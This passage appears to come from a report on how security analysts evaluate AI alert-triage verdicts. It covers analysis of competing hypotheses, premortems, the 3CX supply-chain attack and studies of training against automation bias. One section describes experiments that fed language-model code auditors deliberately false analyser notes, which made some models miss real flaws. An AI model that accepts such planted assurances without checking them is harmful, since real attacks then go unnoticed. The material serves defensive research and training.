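The backup verdict depends on at least three assumptions: only the backup software uses the account, the outside address belongs to the provider, and the company's administrators wrote the schedule. The analyst can check who owns the address with one phone call to the provider. Proving that nobody else has the password is much harder, so the analyst may have to state that as an assumption and look for other evidence against theft.

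### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) compares several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* in 1999. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
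4. Remove evidence that fits every explanation equally well.
5. Rank the explanations by how much evidence is inconsistent with them. The one with the least is the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future observations that would change the ranking.

The table below replaces "consistent" and "inconsistent" with probabilities so that analysts can calculate likelihood ratios. It adds a third explanation, that an administrator copied the data for a legitimate reason, such as a move to a new provider. The percentages are invented estimates of how often each piece of evidence would appear if a given explanation were true.

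| Evidence | Scheduled backup | Copy by an administrator | Theft | Backup ÷ theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login used the correct password. | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| The transfer took place at night. | 90% | 30% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The server's antivirus program raised no alert. | 99% | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| The schedule lists a 02:10 job for this account. | 95% | 10% | 25% | 3.8 |
| The provider's records show the data arriving in the company's own storage. | 98% | 20% | 1% | 98 |

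Suppose the agent has only the first four pieces of evidence, and that before seeing them the analyst puts the chances at 85% for a backup, 10% for an administrator and 5% for theft. The password, the time and the quiet antivirus program together lower the chance of theft only to about 4%. The schedule entry lowers it to 1.2%. (This calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent of each other under each explanation.)

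The provider's records would best distinguish between the explanations. The chance of theft falls to about 0.01% if they show the data arriving and rises to 33% if they don't, in which case the analyst should escalate. Asking only who owns the outside address would be less decisive, because a thief can rent storage from the same provider.

Standard ACH would rank these explanations without using the 85%, 10% and 5%. An analyst who followed it exactly would get the same ranking in a company where half of such transfers were thefts.

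### The premortem

In a premortem, people suppose that a conclusion has already proved wrong and explain how it happened. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the technique for project plans, but it also suits verdicts:

1. Announce the failure as a fact: "It is next Friday. The transfer was a theft, and we closed the alert."
2. Have each person spend a few minutes alone writing down how that happened.
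3. Collect the explanations and discard none of them yet.
4. For each one, ask which record would reveal it today.
5. Check the records that are quick to open or that would reverse the verdict.

A premortem can produce explanations that nobody put in the ACH table. One is that an attacker wrote some of the evidence. A thief with the right access could have added the 02:10 job to the schedule a day earlier, so the analyst should check who created the job and when. If the job is three years old, the schedule entry is better evidence than it was before the check.

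An analyst can do a premortem alone in two minutes, but loses the main benefit of a group, which is that colleagues know different things.

### Conditions that would reverse the verdict

The analyst can also decide in advance what would change the verdict, because once people have seen a record, they can easily find a reason why it doesn't matter.

1. Before opening more records, write down an observation that would reverse the verdict.
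2. Make it specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
3. Check that it would be rare if the verdict were right and much more common if it were wrong.
4. Decide what to do if it occurs, who will look for it, and until when.

For the backup alert, the analyst could write: "Reopen this alert if the provider has no record of the transfer by 09:00, or if the account logs in from any machine except the backup server in the next 30 days." A condition like "reopen if anything suspicious turns up" is too vague to oblige anyone to reopen the alert.

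Analysts do not reliably choose conditions that could prove them wrong. In the experiment by Dhami and colleagues, analysts trained in ACH listed 68 things to watch for. Only 19 would have counted against the analyst's conclusion, while 22 would have supported it and 27 could have done either.

### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023, security software correctly warned about an attack involving a desktop phone app from 3CX, a company with more than 600,000 business customers. Many people decided the warnings were false alarms.

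According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a 3CX employee downloaded a malware-infected version of some trading software. The attackers used the malware to enter 3CX's network and reach the systems where the company builds its app for Windows and Mac. 3CX then distributed the altered app to its customers. Axios' *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023) reports that 3CX said the attackers were a group backed by the North Korean state.

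BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* found that one infected copy carried a genuine 3CX digital signature dated 3 March. On 22 March, several security products began flagging the app's behaviour. That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were seeing the same alerts (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). The security company CrowdStrike reported the attack publicly on 29 March.

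3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes him as saying that staff checked the app on VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs, which "gave our app the all clear". They checked again a few days later and got the same result. But Galea also said, in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, that phone apps set off false alarms quite often, so "we didn't take it that seriously".

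The reasons for trusting the app were much weaker than they looked:

| Reason to trust the app | If the app was harmless | If attackers had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| It had 3CX's digital signature. | Expected | Also expected, because 3CX signed the altered version |
| It came from 3CX's official server. | Expected | Also expected, because 3CX distributed the altered version |
| VirusTotal found nothing. | Very likely | Still likely, because antivirus programs often miss new malware |

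Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* warned customers that avoiding unofficial download sites had not protected them, because the official app had been tampered with before 3CX signed it. The key assumption was that 3CX had meant to ship whatever it signed. A signature shows who signed a program but cannot rule out earlier tampering.

The second VirusTotal check added very little to the first, because mostly the same antivirus programs scanned the same app. A file scan was also a poor test of these alerts, which concerned what the app did when it ran.

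Galea's argument from past false alarms was more reasonable. If nearly all alerts about phone apps are false, the next one probably is too. That justifies starting with a low estimate that the alert is real, but 3CX still needed evidence that could distinguish this alert from the earlier ones. One product had reported a "penetration framework or shellcode", which is code that attackers use to take control of a computer. 3CX's developers could have asked what had triggered that description and whether their own source code contained it, and they were better placed than any customer to find out.

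Many customers made the mistake harder to correct by telling their security products to ignore the app, often in terms that were too broad, according to Fortinet. Elastic warned against adding exceptions for these alerts. An exception can suppress later warnings that would show the original judgment was wrong. Organisations can reduce this risk by making each exception expire at the program's next update, and by cancelling it if a second security product reports the same behaviour.

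Even a correct AI verdict may not persuade people. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* says that the company's AI blocked the update days before the public reports, that its researchers took almost a day to understand why, and that some customers overrode the block. This is a vendor's account of its own success, so it deserves some caution, but the reaction it describes fits the other reports.

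*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses 3CX to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before closing alerts. People dismissed the alerts about 3CX, but an agent that treats a valid signature as proof of safety would make the same mistake much faster.

The damage could have been far worse. Axios reported that Kaspersky researchers found the attackers had targeted only a handful of cryptocurrency firms, though MITRE also lists the defence sector as a target.

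### AI code auditors and false assurances

AI systems can also accept an assurance without checking it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether pieces of C and C++ code had a security flaw, and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers built the analyser so they could control which notes were true.

The study used pairs of functions, one with a real flaw and the other the same function after programmers had fixed it. Some flawed functions had an added note giving false assurance, such as that line 12 checks a value when it doesn't. Some fixed functions had an added note falsely warning that a safety check was missing. A model could disprove either note by reading the code. The whole study included 916 pairs and 16,572 audits.

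| Result for the model deepseek-chat | False assurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with true notes | 75% | 67% |
| Correct verdicts with false notes | 64% | 79% |
| Answers that disputed the false note | 28% | 80% |

False alarms made the model more accurate because it searched for the missing check and found it, whereas false assurances could lead it to stop searching. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the seven. Some models seemed unaffected only because they labeled nearly everything vulnerable.

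Proving that a check is absent is harder than finding one that exists, which could explain part of the difference. But deepseek-chat could usually find the error when asked to verify each note separately. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in a new set, an increase that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note did not help.

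Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. In one call, the model compared each note with the code. In a second call, it was given the list of notes that had failed and judged the function. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

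The separate checker wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings, but only 2% of the true assurances. A SOC that copies this design should therefore use the checker mainly on the reasons for closing an alert. If the checker can also dismiss reasons for escalating, the SOC may miss real attacks.

These tests used single functions and deliberately false notes, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a SOC, but the risk is similar. An agent that reads "known backup account" or "signed by a trusted publisher" in another tool's output may stop investigating, and the two tools will then appear to agree even though only one examined the evidence.

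### Does ACH improve judgment?

Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but later experiments do not support that description.

Dhami and colleagues tested 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had been given half a day of ACH training. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man came from. They received 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke, and were told how common each fact was in each tribe. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The right answer was Conda, the tribe that made up 30%. There was a 46% chance that he came from Conda.

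| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each fact separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Gave a final answer that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

ACH made the analysts more careful about evidence, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate. Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. With so few people, though, the true effect of ACH could be anywhere from lowering accuracy by about 24 points to raising it by about 29.

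The ACH group probably lost some of what it gained elsewhere by neglecting the base rates. The published probabilities imply that the 12 facts fitted Conda and the smallest tribe, Acanda, about equally well. Conda was six times as large, so the man was about six times as likely to belong to it. An analyst needed both the facts and the tribe sizes to identify Conda, because the facts alone could not separate it from Acanda and the sizes alone favored the largest tribe, which was also wrong.

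Other tests give little more support:

- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, studied probability estimates from the same 50 analysts and found that ACH did not make them more accurate.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people evidence of varying reliability and found no advantage from ACH.
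- Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case. Students with ACH training and students who had only read about biases both favoured questions that could clear the suspect.
- Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its intelligence staff, and found no significant effect on confirmation bias. The participants were seven intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London, according to notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents.

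Mandel and colleagues found that a different method worked much better. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the estimates of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. A SOC could do the same for an important verdict by having three analysts write down their probabilities separately before discussing the case.

### The case for ACH

Supporters of ACH can reply that hardly anyone in these experiments used it properly. In the tribe experiment, only five of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires. Dhami and colleagues accept that researchers should test ACH as Heuer designed it, but they point out that a British defence manual gives a different procedure, in which analysts add up scores for supporting evidence. These results are still a fair guide to what analysts will do after a course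 in ACH, which is what an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to teach it.

The notes on Hypothesis suggest that analysts show little confirmation bias today because Heuer's ideas have already spread through the profession. The tribe experiment gives this some support, since 14 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table in the ACH layout without being told to. If the ideas have spread this way, comparing trained and untrained analysts would underestimate the value of ACH, but teaching it to today's analysts would bring little further benefit.

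Some older evidence is more favourable to ACH. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) describes a 2000 comparison in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. Dhami and colleagues also describe a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no analysis experience, but not among experienced analysts. New SOC staff might therefore benefit more than the British analysts did, although such a small study is weak evidence.

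Heuer's chapter recommends ACH partly because it leaves a record of how the analyst reached the conclusion, which helps when somebody has to review a decision months later. But nine of the 25 trained analysts gave a final answer that did not match their own table, so a reviewer who relied on the table would have misunderstood their reasoning.

The most useful reply, from the notes on Hypothesis, is to read "inconsistent" as a likelihood ratio far below 1 and "consistent" as one far above 1. ACH then comes close to the calculation in the backup table, as long as the analyst also counts supporting evidence and starts from the base rate. For an alert, an analyst can keep the list of explanations and the comparison of evidence but drop the rule about ignoring supporting evidence.

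A shorter exercise has better experimental support. Dhami and colleagues cite 1984 research in which people dismissed less conflicting evidence when they imagined how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way. 3CX's staff could have asked whether one positive result on VirusTotal would have convinced them the app was malicious. If they would have dismissed it as another false alarm, they should not have treated a clean result as proof of safety.

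### Premortems and devil's advocates

Experiments on premortems have mostly measured what people think of, not whether their final judgments are right. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer and more specific explanations of an event when told it had definitely happened. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins reported in 2010 that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been overconfident. An analyst who does a premortem on every harmless alert may escalate more of them, so each explanation should lead to a specific record.

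Devil's advocacy has a different problem, because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue the same position. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tried. A SOC manager who wants real challenge should therefore look for someone who already doubts a verdict before assigning the role to someone who agrees with it. Most alerts have no sincere dissenter, though, and an assigned one may still notice a missing record.

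*Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* recommends that teams responding to cyberattacks use both devil's advocates and repeated rounds of ACH. In each round, the team identifies evidence that would disprove an explanation, then looks for it. This is a sensible way to direct an investigation, whether or not ACH works well as a scoring method.

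An AI system can play devil's advocate for a few cents and without fatigue. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had a language model argue against another AI system's recommendation while groups of people discussed it. They found some evidence that this helped the groups rely on the recommendation more appropriately.

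The results from security work are mixed. AIDA's challenger mainly removed false alarms and did not reduce missed attacks, but the separate checker in Liu and Gao's experiment helped one model find more real flaws. That checker compared specific claims with the code instead of arguing against the verdict in general. An analyst who uses an AI as a devil's advocate should likewise ask it for objections that name a specific claim and the record that would disprove it. The analyst can then check the record instead of judging how persuasive the AI's argument sounds.

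## Whether training helps analysts catch AI errors

An organisation that wants its analysts to catch more AI errors can train them in four main ways:

- tell them that AI makes mistakes
- let them work with an AI that makes mistakes, then show them which answers were wrong
- teach them which kinds of case a particular model gets wrong
- teach general reasoning skills, such as looking for disconfirming evidence

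A good test compares trained people with similar untrained people and gives both groups a mix of right and wrong AI answers. If every answer were wrong, training that taught people to reject everything would look perfect. Very little of the evidence comes from security staff, so it also matters how closely each experiment resembles their work.

### Warnings and courses about AI

In Microsoft's phishing trial, every analyst who saw the agent's verdicts also learned how often the agent was wrong, so the trial cannot show whether that warning helps.

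In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three written cases, then gave them an argument for a different diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

This study is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The students rarely followed ChatGPT anyway, so there was little over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake.

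*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a lesson about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false statements on their reasoning. So if a survey shows that analysts trust AI less after a course, a SOC can't assume they will catch more errors.

Longer courses have not been fairly tested. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

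Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

Wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken the course, but the course may have helped. Without an untrained group, we can't tell whether other doctors would have lost the same 14 points or more. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice raising one group's scores rather than wrong advice lowering the other's. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also enrolled only people who had taken AI training.

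Experiments in which people experience an automated aid's errors suggest that training can reduce automation bias. An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it, which may be true if "prevent" means eliminate.

### Experiencing the errors

Researchers in Berlin studied this with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the aid by opening gauges and graphs, but has other tasks to do at the same time.

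Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, then made three errors:

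| The aid's error | Mistake by the student | Warning only | Warning and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault | Overlooked the fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed another fault | Overlooked the fault | 22% | 18% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | Followed the diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experiencing missed faults made students much better at catching the next one, but no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small. The percentages for the first missed fault represent 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other.

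The group that received only a warning caught up by the second missed fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a SOC, the first missed fault could be a real attack, and analysts might never find out they had missed it.

The same research group had earlier run the opposite experiment, in which the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. In a later experiment, 45 people used a similar simulation a week after training, and those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses.

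A false benign verdict is more like a wrong diagnosis than a missed fault, because detection software has already raised an alert and the AI explains it incorrectly. Practice with attacks that raise no alert would therefore probably not help analysts reject these verdicts.

The best evidence that experience reduces this sort of error comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The study tested 88 engineering students who had shown that they could diagnose faults without help, and all of them had received a warning. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

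The earlier error occurred during the main session, not in training, but a training exercise could provide the same experience. It is less clear how long the benefit would last, because the aid gave only 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final error, whereas an analyst in the example of 10,000 alerts would read nearly 1,900 correct benign verdicts for each wrong one.

More checking does not always lead to better decisions. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Four of those five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. SOC analysts trained to open the right logs could similarly overlook what the logs contain.

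### Learning where a particular model fails

Analysts could also learn which of a model's verdicts deserve the most suspicion. GPT-5.5, for example, was much worse at investigating slow invoice fraud than attacks with a sharp anomaly. An analyst who knew this could spend more time checking verdicts that unusual payment requests are benign and less time on other verdicts.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested this approach on people who had to say whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light. An algorithm first looked for groups of photos on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. Each group became a short lesson:

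1. The person judged one photo from the group with the AI's help.
2. They learned whether they and the AI had been right.
3. They read a description of the group, saw more photos from it, and learned how accurate people and the AI were on it.

At the end, they repeated any lesson in which they had answered wrongly. Each version of the experiment had about 50 participants.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
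|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by about five percentage points, and people who took them did better than both the AI alone and people working without it. But they also chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%), so some of the gain may have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers rather than from catching its errors.

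It is also unclear how much the descriptions added. People who practised on examples with feedback but no descriptions scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than people who had no lessons. But the difference between that score and the 82.6% scored with descriptions could also be due to chance.

The lessons had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) suggests two reasons. The descriptions may have been inaccurate, because the algorithm was only moderately good at finding failure patterns the researchers already knew about. Also, a person who correctly suspects the AI is wrong may still not know the right answer.

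Not knowing the answer is less of a problem in alert triage, where an analyst who distrusts a benign verdict can escalate the alert. Stringham and colleagues measured how well people predict when an AI will fail, which suits triage better. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen people improved, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the study had no untrained group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

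Even a simple failure pattern can be hard to learn. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) used a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine examples, only 25 of 50 online workers could state the right lessons. The taught group scored about the same overall as an untaught group (58.2 and 57.6 out of 100). The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

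#### Which failures are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which patterns to teach. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

Suppose an agent wrongly closes 60 alerts in a year, 15 of them about invoice fraud, and correctly closes 285 other alerts about invoices. The invoice pattern's coverage is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. Its error ratio is 15 ÷ 285, or about 0.05, so one in 20 of the closed invoice alerts was closed wrongly.

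The researchers counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time. They note that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and a SOC should set it far lower. In the earlier cost example, reviewing benign verdicts was worthwhile once more than about 0.7% of them were wrong, so the invoice pattern would easily exceed that threshold.

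There may be less to teach analysts as models improve. On a set of school maths problems, five patterns met the 0.5 threshold for GPT-3.5 and covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one pattern met the threshold for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors. The lessons can also go out of date when a vendor updates its model, and an analyst who still follows them may check the wrong verdicts.

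### General reasoning skills

Reasoning skills should stay useful when the AI model changes. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues taught people about confirmation bias and other biases with videos or with computer games that gave personal feedback. The games reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately and 24% two months later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. But the tests covered the same biases as the lessons, so people may have learned to recognise the type of question without changing how they make decisions elsewhere.

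Whether training helps analysts catch AI errors depends partly on transfer, which means using what one has learned in a different situation. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested transfer in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) with 290 graduate students. Depending on their timetables, the students received debiasing training before or after they worked on a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is good evidence that the skill can transfer, although the study covered a single decision and the students had no AI advice.

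Training can also improve probability estimates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6–11% compared with an untrained group. A 10% improvement would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is modest but well worth an hour of training.

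ACH training was not as successful with British intelligence analysts, who neglected the base rates. The forecasting course may have done better because it taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. A SOC buying a "critical thinking" course should therefore ask which habits it teaches and whether they include using base rates.

### Could a short course make matters worse?

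*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with a little knowledge of AI followed its advice more than people with none. The study tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

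The researchers scored each person's background in AI using questions about how much they had heard about it, their experience with it and their factual knowledge. They estimated that people changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time at the lowest scores, 25% at intermediate scores and 16% at the highest. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

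These percentages count right and wrong advice together, and changing an answer is sometimes right. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with little AI background, about 50% of changes corrected a mistake rather than abandoning a right answer. Among those with the most, the share was nearly 70%.

The 16% figure is also an extrapolation, because the published formula gives it for a background score of 1.0 and nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The plain averages also peaked near the middle and then fell, so the pattern is probably real, but its effect on behaviour is small.

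More importantly, Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone. People who have heard a lot about AI may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Hearing about AI from friends or in the news is also very different from taking a course in which people see AI fail. The study is a reason to test a short course before relying on it, but it is not evidence that the course would do harm.

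The training experiments provide more direct reasons for concern. After the lessons from Stringham and colleagues, people became worse at predicting the AI's failures in four subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied lessons that did not fit. In the 2021 experiment with the simulated AI, taught workers more often handed over questions that the AI got wrong. (They could not see its answers, which may explain some of this.)

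In a security operations center, an analyst who learns that an agent is "good at phishing" might stop checking its verdicts on a new type of phishing that it handles badly. Longer training would not necessarily prevent this, because the analyst's mistake is applying a lesson too broadly.

### Changing the work instead of the people

Organisations can also change how they present AI verdicts to analysts. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such change in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other language models.

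Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could be from about 1 to 14 points. Every doctor had taken AI training, so the information helped people who already knew about AI's weaknesses.

The traffic light gave doctors a second opinion on the case as well as a reminder to be careful. That opinion may have been unusually good, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. If the models all make the same mistake, the light will be green even though the verdict is wrong.

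#### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

Another option is to have people make their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. It also tested making people wait for the AI's answer and making them request it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

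Deciding first may also lead to under-reliance, because people can become attached to their own answer. The medical students in the experiment by Kıyak and colleagues all decided first, and they gave ChatGPT's advice about half as much weight as people usually give advice in similar experiments. Participants in the aircraft study also decided first, and they changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much the order mattered.

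An analyst who decides before seeing the AI's verdict loses most of the time the AI saves. Deciding first is therefore more practical for a small sample of alerts, or for verdicts that would do great damage if wrong, than for the whole queue.

#### Comparing the costs

An organisation pays for most training once per analyst, but deciding first takes extra time on every alert. At the $60 an hour used in the earlier cost example, a 20-hour course costs $1,200 in an analyst's time and a one-hour course costs $60.

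Suppose that either course raises an analyst's chance of catching a wrong benign verdict by ten percentage points without adding false alarms, and that a missed attack costs $5,000. The course then saves an average of $500 for each wrong verdict the analyst reviews. If one benign verdict in 1,900 is wrong:

| Course | Cost | Wrong verdicts needed to repay it | Benign verdicts the analyst has to review |
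|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $1,200 | 2.4 | About 4,600 |
| 1 hour | $60 | 0.12 | About 230 |

The ten-point gain is an assumption, and the longer course might achieve more. But when errors are this rare, a long course is hard to justify for an analyst who reviews few verdicts, especially if the benefit fades before they encounter the next error.

### How far the results apply to security analysts

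None of these training experiments tested security analysts on wrong AI verdicts. The ACH experiment trained intelligence analysts, but they had no AI advice, and Microsoft's trial gave security analysts wrong verdicts but did not compare trained with untrained people. The other results come from people whose work or study is quite different:

| Type of training | People tested | Time before the test |
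|---|---|---|
| Warning | Medical students | None |
| Experiencing errors | Engineering students | Up to about two hours in the main experiments, a week in one |
| Learning where a model fails | Online workers, doctoral students and their friends | None, or only minutes |
| General reasoning | Graduate students, volunteer forecasters and others | Weeks or months |

The training that deals most directly with AI errors has the least evidence of lasting benefits. Reasoning courses have better evidence, but the experiments on them did not test whether people caught an AI's mistakes.

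The spacecraft simulation resembles work in a SOC in several ways. The operators had several tasks at once, the aid was usually right, and they had to open the underlying readings to check it. But they were students who had learned about seven possible faults, and the readings always contained enough information to identify the right one. An analyst may face an attack that nobody has described before, with half the logs missing. Experiencing an AI's errors in training could make that analyst more willing to check its conclusions, but the remaining logs may not show whether they are right.

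The doctors in the language-model trials received more realistic AI advice, written as a plausible argument. In the 2025 trial they had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, whereas analysts in Microsoft's trial spent two or three minutes on an email. A doctor who accepts wrong advice despite having 12 minutes to check it may not know what to look for, but an analyst with two minutes may know and not have time to check, and a course would do little about that.

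## How to design and score training exercises

Analysts need practice to get better at catching wrong verdicts, and live work provides little of it. Suppose an analyst reads 100 benign verdicts a day and about one in 1,900 is wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts. The analyst would see about 12 wrong verdicts a year and may never learn about the ones they accepted.

Exercises can supply more errors, along with the answers. The programme below combines methods that researchers have tested only separately, and mostly outside security.

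### A programme built on closed cases

Training exercises are built from closed cases whose outcome the organisation knows, such as fully investigated incidents and harmless alerts that the system's owner explained. The agent's own past mistakes make the most realistic exercises, but an organisation can only collect the mistakes somebody noticed, which were probably easier to spot. Attacks staged by the organisation's own testers help fill this gap, because the testers know what they did even if nobody caught it.

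For each case, the analyst works through five steps:

1. Read the alert and the records, then write down a verdict and a probability.
2. Read the agent's verdict, evidence, reasoning and confidence.
3. Write a challenge that names the weakest part of the agent's case and a record that could prove it wrong, then open that record.
4. Accept the verdict, reject it, or answer "not enough data".
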